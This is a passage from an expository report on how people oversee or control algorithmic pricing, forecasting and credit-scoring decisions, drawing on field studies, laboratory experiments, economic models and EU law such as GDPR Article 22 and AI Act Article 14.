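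The hotel model can show roughly when each kind of inaction is worse, with one addition. Garcia and colleagues assume that the software may lack information but makes no errors of its own. Suppose instead that its prices contain a random error *e*, unrelated to anything else. Writing *σ*² for the variance of each part, the expected loss when the manager does nothing is proportional to:

- under control: *σx*² + *σy*² + *σz*²
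- under oversight, with no exaggeration: *σe*² + *σy*² + *σz*²

In both cases the hotel misses what only the manager could have known. Inaction is therefore less harmful under oversight if the software's errors vary less than the information it adds (*σe* < *σx*).

For the nine hotels, the estimate of *σx* is 0.038, or about 3.8% of the price. Small errors would hardly matter, but rare large ones could. If one price in a hundred were wrong by 50% and the rest had no error, *σe*² would be 0.0025, compared with 0.0014 for *σx*². The hotel would lose more from those few prices than it gained from all the automatic updates. A manager who caught only the largest errors could restore most of the benefit, and so could a limit on how far a price may move in a day. Under human control, the manager would have to attend to every out-of-date price.

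The default sometimes makes little difference, as at Zara. The median markdown its software recommended in winter 2010 was zero, so in at least half of cases a manager who left the price unchanged would also have followed the advice.

The three cases cannot show which default causes better results, because the companies differ in too many other ways. The average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, while the hotel managers fit pricing around their other work. Zalando and Zara used software designed for their own business, while the hotels bought advice from a company with its own interests. The outcome measures also differ: profit over two weeks at Zalando, estimated losses at the hotels and clearance revenue at Zara.

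A hotel could test the effect of the default alone by letting recommended prices take effect automatically for a random half of its arrival dates and requiring approval for the rest. None of the three studies ran such a test.

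## Laboratory experiments on handing decisions over

A company that tests a new default puts real prices and stock at risk. Laboratory researchers avoid that risk, and they can let one group change a system's decisions, deny another group that power, and keep almost everything else the same. They can also let people refuse the system altogether, which shows how much control people want before they will use it. This is harder to learn in a company where using the software is already part of the job.

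The three experiments with the most detailed results compare full delegation with human control, although some of the researchers call human control "oversight".

### A little power over a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when they would make bigger ones themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

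In their first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted how well 20 real American students had done in a standardized maths test. Each prediction was a percentile, so 60 meant that a student did better than 60% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

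Three groups had to choose at the start between their own forecasts and the model's. Their choices depended heavily on whether they could change what the model predicted:

| What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tightened the limit. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. That share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of five, and 68% with a limit of two. Two percentiles is very little for a model that is typically off by 17.5, and participants with this limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Participants seem to have wanted some say in the forecasts and to have cared little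 about how much.

This wish may have little to do with algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same preference when the forecasts came from an earlier participant instead of a model. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a similar result in which people underused both human and AI agents that clearly outperformed them. Reluctance to give up authority would explain both results better than distrust of software.

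The groups that could change the forecasts also made smaller errors on average than the group that could not. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to wider use of the model, because people who relied on their own judgment were much more likely to make large errors. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people's changes made the model's forecasts better. In a third experiment, people used the model for ten forecasts before choosing a method for the next ten. Those who had been able to change its forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Limiting changes to 10 percentiles led to better forecasts later than allowing any change.

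### What people do with the power to adjust

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same forecasting task to look more closely at the changes people make. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted the results of 20 students in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive predictions from the statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected human predictions that never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles.

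For 108 participants, the prediction they received became their final answer automatically. The other 184 saw the prediction already entered on the screen and could change it before submitting.

| | Full delegation | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | About 73% |
| Average error of the final prediction, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |

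When people could change the algorithm's predictions, they were more willing to use it and more confident in the result, but slightly less accurate. The loss was 0.6 percentiles, or about 3% of the average error, though chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, typically by about 11 percentiles. Changes this large can do little harm overall because many of them cancel out. Careless changes raise the average error mainly where the algorithm was nearly right. If a prediction is 20 percentiles too low, moving it by 11 in a random direction gives an error of 9 or 31, which still averages 20. If it is only 5 too low, the same move gives an error of 6 or 16, which averages 11.

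Sele and Chugunova found that participants changed the worst predictions less often, and by less, than the others. They changed 60% of the predictions that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the rest, and moved those they changed by an average of 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3. This contradicts a reason companies often give for keeping a person involved, which is that the person will catch the worst mistakes. Participants who had received predictions from the source they preferred were no better at correcting them than those who had not.

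The participants had little chance of doing better. They had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback, so they could not tell a student who had done unexpectedly well from an ordinary one with the same profile. The experiment is good evidence that people should not be expected to find large errors by rechecking the system's own data. It is much weaker evidence about a shop manager who knows that there is a race on Wednesday. Sele and Chugunova write in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary of the study on Oxford Law Blogs, that the balance between use and accuracy depends on the system's reliability, the person's expertise and the person's access to the system's inputs.

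### Decisions about other people

Participants in these forecasting experiments chose whether to use a system themselves. On a digital labour platform, an algorithm that workers did not choose may allocate their tasks and evaluate their performance. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) uses a controlled experiment to compare management by a human, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight. Its preliminary findings are that adding oversight to algorithmic management can improve the decisions and increase workers' trust.

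The improvement in decisions conflicts with what Sele and Chugunova found, but the two results cannot yet be compared. The abstract gives the direction of both effects but not their size. It also does not specify whether the overseer had to approve each decision or could step in after the algorithm had acted, so the experiment may concern either human control or human oversight under the default-based definition.

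Workers' trust and the quality of decisions also need to be measured separately. Workers might feel reassured that a manager is watching even if she never changes anything. They might distrust an algorithm that allocates tasks well, because they cannot see how it does so or appeal to anyone when it makes a mistake.

### When wider use outweighs lower accuracy

A system helps only when people use it, so a company may do better with a slightly worse system that more of its staff accept. If people are free to refuse, the average error across everyone is:

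average error = (share who use the system × error with it) + (share who refuse × error without it)

Letting people change an algorithm's forecasts can lead more of them to use it, but can also make the forecasts they end up with less accurate. Suppose a bakery chain has 100 branches, and each manager can choose whether to use forecasting software. Managers who forecast alone are off by 30 loaves a day. The software is off by 20, or by 22 if managers can change its forecasts. The table compares a chain whose managers are sceptical of software with one whose managers are already willing to use it.

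| | Branches using the software | Error where they use it | Average error, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical managers, no changes | 40 | 20 | 26.0 |
| Sceptical managers, changes allowed | 70 | 22 | 24.4 |
| Willing managers, no changes | 80 | 20 | 22.0 |
| Willing managers, changes allowed | 87 | 22 | 23.0 |

If managers are sceptical, the chain should allow changes. Average error rises by 2 loaves at each of the 40 branches that would have used the software anyway, but falls by 8 at each of another 30 branches. If managers are willing, error rises by 2 loaves at each of 80 branches and falls by 8 at only seven, so the chain's average gets worse. Even if all 100 branches took up the adjustable software, the average error would be 22 loaves, the same as without changes.

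The experiments suggest that forecasting tests like these resemble the sceptical chain. If the power to make changes raises the error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, as in Zurich, and raises use from 32% to 76%, as in the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the benefit of wider use outweighs the added error when people's own forecasts are off by more than about 18.4 percentiles. With the smaller rise in use from the online experiment, from 47% to about 70%, the threshold is about 19.2. These figures are rough because they combine different groups of people and different limits on changes, but they are consistent with the smaller errors that Dietvorst and colleagues observed when people could adjust the model.

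The rise of seven percentage points in Zurich cannot be included in the same calculation, because participants there who turned down the algorithm received an equally accurate human prediction. The experiment shows that the power to make changes affects both use and accuracy, but it does not show which effect matters more.

The benefit also depends on who the additional users are. If the 30 sceptical managers the bakery persuades to use the software already forecast as well as it does, their branches gain nothing. If they are the managers most inclined to change its forecasts, the error when they use it may be well above 22.

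A company can also require everyone to use the software. Allowing changes then no longer increases adoption, and the bakery's average error would be 20 with fixed forecasts and 22 with changes allowed. But requiring people to use software doesn't guarantee that they follow its advice, as Zara found when its managers rejected many of the recommended prices.

### A pricing game against a rival

The bakery calculation assumes that one branch's choice does not affect another's results. This assumption fails when firms compete, because a rival may respond to the algorithm. Normann and colleagues studied such a case with 300 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

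Each person ran a firm that competed with one other firm to sell the same product to 60 computerized customers. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each customer bought one unit from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less, and the firms split the customers equally if their prices matched. Production cost nothing. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so its expected length was 20 rounds. Everyone played five games, with opponents randomly reassigned before each new game.

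If both firms charged 4, each earned 120. A firm that charged 3 against a rival's 4 won all the customers and earned 180, while the rival earned nothing. In a single round, each firm would therefore have a reason to undercut. Over many rounds, both could earn more by keeping prices high, as long as each expected the other to retaliate if undercut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it requires no agreement between the firms.

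The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms in simulations, and it did not learn further during the experiment. It charged 4 in the first round, and again whenever both firms had charged 4 in the previous round or both had charged 1. After any other pair of prices, it charged 1. This strategy, known as win-stay lose-shift, punishes a rival for undercutting but then allows both firms to return to the high price.

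One hundred people set prices without an algorithm. Another hundred could delegate pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and if they did, they could not intervene until the game ended. The last hundred could ask for recommendations at the start of each game. If they did, the algorithm's price appeared in the entry field in every round, but they kept human control because they could accept it or type another.

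#### Adoption and adherence

Across the five games, people chose the algorithm 53% of the time when that meant full delegation and 83% of the time when they could override it. Both rates fell with experience, from 70% in the first game to 47% in the last under full delegation, and from 86% to 77% when people could override the algorithm.

But players who chose to receive recommendations did not have to follow them. Irlenbusch warns that use alone does not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, and here it does not even show how often they followed it. When the algorithm recommended 4, players accepted in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. If they followed about 64% of recommendations overall, which is near the middle of these ranges, the algorithm determined about 53% of prices, the same share as under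 full delegation, even though adoption was much higher.

#### What happened to prices

The market price is the lower of the two firms' prices, which is what customers pay.

| | First game | Last game | Average of the five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.95 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.79 |
| Recommendations available | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.40 |

Normann and colleagues had expected the algorithm to raise prices, but it did so only in the first game and only under full delegation. By the last game, people without an algorithm had learned to collude and charged the highest prices. The evidence is strong that they charged more than people who received the algorithm's recommendations. It is weaker for the comparison with full delegation, where the difference is significant in a regression but not in a simpler test of the group averages (*p* = 0.11).

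Under full delegation, two firms that both used the algorithm always charged 4. In mixed markets, where only one firm used it, some opponents charged 3 against the algorithm's 4, matched its price of 1 in the next round, and undercut it again when it returned to 4. Over two rounds, this earned the opponent 210 and the firm with the algorithm 30, whereas each would have earned 240 if both had charged 4 throughout. Normann and colleagues found this cycle in 44 of the 127 mixed markets and suggest that the players wanted to beat their opponent, even if it meant earning less themselves. The firms they undercut earned only 21 a round on average, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, which gave them a good reason not to delegate again.

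With recommendations, people often followed only part of the strategy. Once someone had undercut, both firms had to charge 1 in the same round before the algorithm would recommend 4 again. A player who tried to be generous and raised the price early could prolong the punishment. In the following hypothetical game, both firms receive recommendations, and after B undercuts, each tries once to return to 4 alone:

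| Round | Recommended price | Firm A charges | Firm B charges | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The market price averages 2.0. If both players had followed every recommendation after the first round, the price would have been 3, 1, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.2. In the experiment, 63% of players also rejected the first recommendation to return to a price of 4 after a punishment had ended. An override that looks sensible in a single round can undo a strategy that works only if both players follow it. This problem does not arise in the bakery, because a manager who changes Tuesday's forecast does not alter what the software predicts for another branch.

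Whether the overrides made the outcome worse depends on whether it is judged for the firms or for their customers. In the last game, the two firms together took in about 187 coins a round without an algorithm, 163 when they could delegate fully, and 133 when they could get recommendations. Every customer bought one unit at any price up to 4, so the lower prices moved money from the firms to their customers without changing how much the firms sold. Customers paid 29% less with recommendations available than with no algorithm.

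## When a person's intervention improves the outcome

Letting people intervene in automated decisions improved results in some studies and worsened them in others, sometimes within the same company. Merchants' overrides raised profit on new car parts but lowered it on old ones, and Zalando gained from some of its managers' discounts and lost from others. Part of the difference arises because some people have information the system lacks, but they can still use it badly.

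### Averaging with the algorithm

People often treat a system's number as a second opinion and settle somewhere between it and their own. As a formula:

final forecast = *w* × algorithm's number + (1 − *w*) × person's own number

The weight *w* is 1 for someone who copies the algorithm and 0 for someone who ignores it.

Suppose a bakery's software forecasts that a branch will sell 100 loaves tomorrow. The manager correctly expects a street party to add 50 loaves, but she forecasts 140 because she remembers ordinary sales as 90 when they are really 100. The best forecast is 150, which she could have reached by adding 50 to the software's forecast. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights gives only 120, because it halves the effect of her faulty memory but also discards half of the extra sales from the street party. No weighted average could produce 150, because it is higher than both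 forecasts.

On a day without a party, she would expect 90 and the average would be 95, which is worse than the software's 100. Equal weights therefore put the average too close to the software's number on the day of the party and too far from it on other days.

The best weight depends on how much her news matters. Let *R* be the effect of what only she knows, and *σ* the typical size of her random errors about everything else. If the software is right about everything else, the expected squared error is *w*²*R*² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*², which is smallest when

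*w* = *σ*² / (*R*² + *σ*²)

If her typical error is 20 loaves, she should give the software all the weight when she has no news, half when her news is worth 20 loaves, and 14% when it is worth 50.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, whether or not they had valuable private information about it. This habit, which the researchers call naive advice-weighting, increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

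Algorithm aversion would explain why people follow good advice too little, but not why the same people follow advice too much when their own judgment is better. A company that only encourages its staff to trust the software would reduce the first mistake but make the second worse.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. If the bakery manager knows that her software uses only past sales, the weather and the day of the week, she can tell that it has missed the street party. If she knows it also uses local events, she should probably leave the forecast alone. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

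A company can also ask people only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) proved in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* that this leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers supported the result. The advantage grows with people's errors in handling data the algorithm already has, such as the bakery manager's memory of ordinary sales. It shrinks with their errors about the private information itself, so asking the manager for an adjustment won't help if she badly misjudges how much bread people eat at a street party.

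The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, reports a field experiment by Kesavan and others (2025) at a car-parts chain in the United States. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. These people changed an input and left the final calculation to the algorithm, whereas the merchants who lowered profit in the earlier experiment replaced an algorithm's conclusion. But the merchants were deciding which products to keep, so the form of the intervention may not explain the whole difference.

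People can also go wrong by mistaking shared information for private information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of AI assistance depends partly on what the AI adds to the person's existing knowledge. One error they study is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping signals as independent. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a week, and last week's sales of 120 justify raising the forecast to 110. The software and a planner each use last week's sales to arrive at 110. If the planner treats their agreement as additional evidence, she may raise the forecast to about 113, even though both forecasts rely on the same sales figure.

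### Limits set in advance

Someone who oversees software may not see a decision in time to adjust it, but she can set limits before the software starts. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out when such limits improve results. In their model, an analyst uses her experience to set a guardrail, which can be a cap, a floor or both. An output within the limits stands, and one outside them moves to the nearest limit:

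final decision = min(cap, max(floor, algorithm's output))

In one example, a petrol station's software recommends a price of $5.10 a gallon. The manager thinks she can't charge more than $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the final price is $5.00. Here a person applies the cap, but software could apply it while she is away. The cap would then be a form of oversight that needs no one's attention when the price is set.

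Suppose the bakery manager sets limits of 80 and 130 loaves, and the software recommends 160. The guardrail caps the order at 130. If the best quantity is 120, the error falls from 40 loaves to 10, but if it is 150, the error rises from 10 to 20. When baking too much and too little cost the same per loaf, the cap helps whenever the best quantity is below 145, halfway between 130 and 160. A cap that is never below the best quantity cannot hurt, because it can only move the order closer to that quantity.

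This seems to favour setting generous limits everywhere, but Chen and colleagues show that a guardrail usually provides no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's limits do not. Suppose the best quantity is always 120, and the manager sets a cap of 130 on four days out of five but a mistaken cap of 110 on the fifth. The software's output is too high half the time and too low the other half:

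| Software's output | Average error without the cap | Average error with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or 150, with little data | 30 | 20 |
| 118 or 122, with a lot of data | 2 | 3.6 |

Even the mistaken cap brings 150 closer to 120 when there is little data. With a lot of data, the correct cap never applies, while the mistaken one still does and makes the result worse. A much higher cap would avoid that harm but would have almost no effect.

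Chen and colleagues identify three cases in which a guardrail can help even when the algorithm has more data. In the first, the algorithm fails to take full account of competitors, perhaps because it has no access to their prices. The manager can then improve profit by matching a competitor's price whenever the algorithm's is higher. This works only if the competitor charges close to the equilibrium price, at which neither firm would gain by changing its price alone; otherwise the manager copies the competitor's mistake.

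In the second case, the algorithm uses the wrong kind of model. Suppose a shop has tried prices of €1, €2, €3 and €4 for a product that costs it almost nothing, and sold 200, 60, 40 and 30 units. Software that fits a straight line to these figures estimates sales as 215 minus 53 times the price, and recommends about €2.03. At that price, the shop would take in about €120. If a manager who remembers only that €1 brought in the most money capped the price there, the shop would take in €200. More sales records at the same four prices would not fix the software's error, because the relationship between price and sales is not a straight line.

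The third case is contaminated data, like the typing error that could have led the water shop's software to propose 500 crates. A manager's idea of a reasonable order barely changes when one figure in the records is wrong, so her limit can stop the error from passing through to the order. Chen and colleagues analyse all three cases with linear regression. Their exact conditions may not apply to more complex software, though such software can have the same faults.

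People sometimes catch errors of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and others (2022) on a child-maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the software that scored each case. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong. The participants in Zurich, who had only the same facts as the model, did not do this. In Wang and others' (2025) field experiment on loan applications, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes, evaluators added more value when they looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and used them to decide when to override.

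A fixed limit also blocks good decisions on unusual days. If the software accounts for the street party and orders 150 loaves, the cap cuts the order to 130. The bakery could instead hold any order outside the limits until the manager approves it. But if she is off sick on the day of the party, the branch gets no bread, so clipping the order to the limit is safer when nobody may be available to approve it.

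### When the person wants something different

Both models so far assume that the person and the company have the same goal. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, drops this assumption and considers a designer who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to a person. The person knows more than the algorithm but may have different preferences. (Xu calls leaving the decision to the person "delegation", which is the opposite of full delegation to the system.)

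According to Xu, the designer gains from leaving the decision to the person only if the designer would make the same choice knowing what the person knows. This must be true whatever the person's information indicates, and that information must be able to change the decision.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to order extra stock before a possible surge in demand. The extra stock earns €600 if the surge comes and loses €400 if it doesn't, so the company should order when the chance of a surge is above 40%. The buyer hates being left with unsold stock and orders only when the chance is above 60%. The software puts the chance at 50%. If the company acts on this alone, it orders every time and earns €100 on average. The buyer has also talked to customers, and what they told him moves the chance up or down:

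| Chance after the buyer's news | When the buyer orders | When the company would order | Average profit if the buyer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | At 80% | At 80% | €200 |
| 70% or 45% | At 70% | At 70% and 45% | €60 |
| 55% or 45% | Never | At 55% and 45% | €0 |

Only the first buyer should make the decision. His good news raises the chance above both the company's threshold and his own, and his bad news lowers it below both. The second buyer has useful information, but the company does better by ignoring him because he turns down orders at 45%, which the company would want.

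In general, a person can raise profit only if the probabilities after their good and bad news are further apart than the two thresholds, which here differ by 20 percentage points. This condition is not sufficient, because the second buyer meets it (70% and 45% are 25 points apart) but still lowers profit.

Better information can make a biased person less useful. If the software puts the chance at 65% and the buyer knows nothing more, he orders, and the company earns €250 on average. He might instead learn something that raises the estimate to 70% three times out of four and lowers it to 50% otherwise. At 50% he refuses to order, although the company would still want the stock, so the company's average profit falls to €225.

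Requiring a person to make every decision can therefore produce worse results than having no person at all. Xu shows that requiring the most accurate possible algorithm can also make results worse, because some information may lead a biased person to a decision the designer would not want. So the best algorithm may reveal more about one outcome than the other. The model leaves out trust, which a company might find hard to keep if it deliberately withheld information from its own buyers.

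The designer in Xu's model can choose case by case, after seeing the prediction, whether to automate the decision or leave it to a person. Xu gives the example of the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports with a risk score above certain thresholds automatically go forward for investigation. For other reports, a social worker sees the score and decides. A company could divide its stock orders the same way, letting the software act when its prediction is so strong that nothing a buyer might know would change the decision.

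To apply the rule, a company would have to know how good each buyer's information is and how far the buyer's preferences differ from its own. Xu assumes that everyone knows both. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, an INSEAD working paper, explains why this is difficult in service work. Employees who talk to customers pick up cues that never enter the data. Because nobody can verify these cues, the employer cannot fully specify in a contract how employees should use them, so employees can serve their own interests instead. Moving the decision to an algorithm removes the distortion caused by employees' self-interest, but it also loses the useful cues.

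A company can partly solve this problem by comparing past overrides with what happened afterwards. If a buyer's refusals to order usually precede weak demand, he probably has good information. If demand is just as strong after his refusals as after his orders, he may simply dislike risk.

### How overrides change what software learns

When software learns from the results of its decisions, an override also affects later decisions. Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang (2026) study this in a model where an algorithm recommends prices and managers accept or override them. CRA, where Cohen works, reports that a manager and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgment is different enough to improve learning without being too biased. Early interventions help mainly by teaching the algorithm, and later ones mainly by correcting its errors.

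An example shows why the timing matters. A shop buys a shirt for €10, has always charged €20 and sells 100 a week, for a profit of €1,000. The software has sales data for only one price, so it cannot predict how customers would respond to another. At €16, the shop might sell 110 shirts and make €660, or 180 and make €1,080. A manager who thinks €20 is too high charges €16 for a week.

If 180 shirts sell, the software keeps the lower price and the shop gains €80 a week. If 110 sell, the software goes back to €20 and the shop takes a one-time loss of €340. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely and sales don't vary randomly. With 50 weeks left in the season, the override gains the shop an average of €1,830. With two weeks left, it loses an average of €90, because the shop has little time to use what it has learned.

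The size of the change also matters. If the manager had charged €19.90, sales under the two possibilities would have differed by less than two shirts, too few to notice among ordinary variation in sales. A price of €5 would have produced a clear signal, but the shop would have lost money on every shirt. This may be what the researchers mean by judgment that is distinct but not too biased.

Overrides can also lead software to make worse decisions later if its data doesn't include the reason for them. Suppose the local football team reaches a final, and the manager raises the price of its shirts to €24 for the week. She still sells 100, so the override was right. But without data about the match, the software might calculate that a higher price loses no customers and keep it. Only 60 shirts would then sell the next week, and the profit would be €840 instead of €1,000. If the manager had recorded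 her reason, the company could have left that week out of the data.

People may also learn too little from their own overrides. Chen, Hu and Li describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) in which an analyst gradually learns how accurate an AI system is. Because she can override the system and never deliberately tests it, she may never find out whether it is better than she is, even if one of them is clearly worse.

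### One person with many decisions

Deciding when to override a system takes time, which someone responsible for hundreds of products may not have. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested how workload affects people's use of an algorithm in *Algorithm Reliance*. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that about 400 people took part.

Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers for five rounds of five minutes each. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and chose one the customer might like from eight others. In the groups with an algorithm, clicking a button displayed and selected its recommendation, but participants could still change the selection before submitting it. This is human control, because a customer received nothing until the participant acted.

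The experiment compared a better algorithm, a worse one and no algorithm, and customers arrived faster for some participants than for others. In the high-load condition, an average of 7.5 customers arrived each minute. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke and when the total wait for it, including time in the queue, was short. They earned nothing for customers still waiting at the end of a round.

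Eight seconds is little time to read four ratings and compare eight jokes. If customers arrived every eight seconds and a participant took 12 seconds to serve each one, she would serve only 25 of the 37 or 38 who came in a round. The 25th would have waited about 100 seconds, even though the participant never stopped working.

Snyder and colleagues found that participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations.

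Advice from the algorithm made service faster than working without it only when the load was high and the algorithm was good, although participants in every group would have earned more by working faster. In the other groups that received advice, deciding whether to take it apparently used up any time that taking it saved. Participants with the good algorithm and high load became especially quick in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted its recommendations by default.

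An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), also tested ways of teaching people about the algorithm. Participants relied on it more afterwards, particularly when they had read an abstract description of its benefits. This helps if the algorithm is good, but a persuasive description of a bad algorithm might increase reliance about as much.

These results suggest that a heavier workload could lead a buyer with hundreds of orders to give the software's number more weight, even when she has information the software lacks. The experiment did not test this directly, because nobody in it had news like the bakery manager's street party. But a buyer who clicks through recommendations quickly has little chance to notice that one of them doesn't account for such an event, or that a delivery has gone missing, as in the inventory game.

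The default affects how a buyer can spend her time. Suppose she has 1,000 orders to deal with in an eight-hour day and needs five minutes to review one properly. Under oversight, she can review 96 and let the other 904 go out. Under human control, she also has to accept each order she doesn't review. If accepting an order takes five seconds, she has time for only 80 proper reviews, about a sixth fewer.

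Which orders she reviews probably matters more than those 16 extra reviews. Suppose she has useful news about 50 of the 1,000 products. If she picks 96 orders at random, about five will be for those products. If she instead starts with the products that suppliers and customers have told her about, and leaves the routine approvals until the afternoon, she can review all 50 before lunch under either oversight or control.

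## The two roles in European law

Two EU laws deal with the human role in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. A buyer who clicks through 900 routine stock orders in an afternoon takes a commercial risk, but if she did the same with loan applications, the refusals might count as automated decisions, even though none took effect until she accepted it. The AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Neither law distinguishes human control from human oversight by what happens when the person does nothing.

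### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask someone at the company to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. This resembles human oversight, because the automated decision stands unless somebody changes it. But the person who was refused has to start the review, whereas an overseer is supposed to look for mistakes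 without being asked.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

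SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score can be a "decision". The CJEU gave the word a broad meaning that can include the result of a calculation. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit.

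The court also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. Anyone subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of its exceptions to calculate such scores lawfully. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, since that law covers the use of scores but not their calculation.

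The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behave. Suppose loan officers at one bank refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, while officers at another ask for payslips and refuse only 600. The score probably amounts to a decision at the first bank but not at the second, though the court didn't set a refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision.

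A high rate of agreement can also mean that the score is good and the officers checked it carefully. A bank would need other evidence to tell careful officers from ones who click without reading, such as how long they spent on each case and what they looked at besides the score. Both kinds of officer have human control under the default-based definition, so it cannot settle the legal question.

It is less certain how the judgment applies to a lender that calculates its own scores. Such a lender can explain them, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. But its decision could depend just as heavily on the score, so a court might well reach the same result.

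### Whether Article 22 will change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would amend Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. In late October 2026, the proposal was still under negotiation and Article 22 had not been amended. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organizations, criticizes the proposal for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

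The new structure for Article 22 may not survive. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop it. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* list no change to Article 22 among the Council's amendments, though a short summary could omit one. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once its members have agreed their own position.

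### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that a system must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are hypothetical and concern software that ranks job applicants.

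| What the person must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it has started to rank everyone with a foreign degree last |
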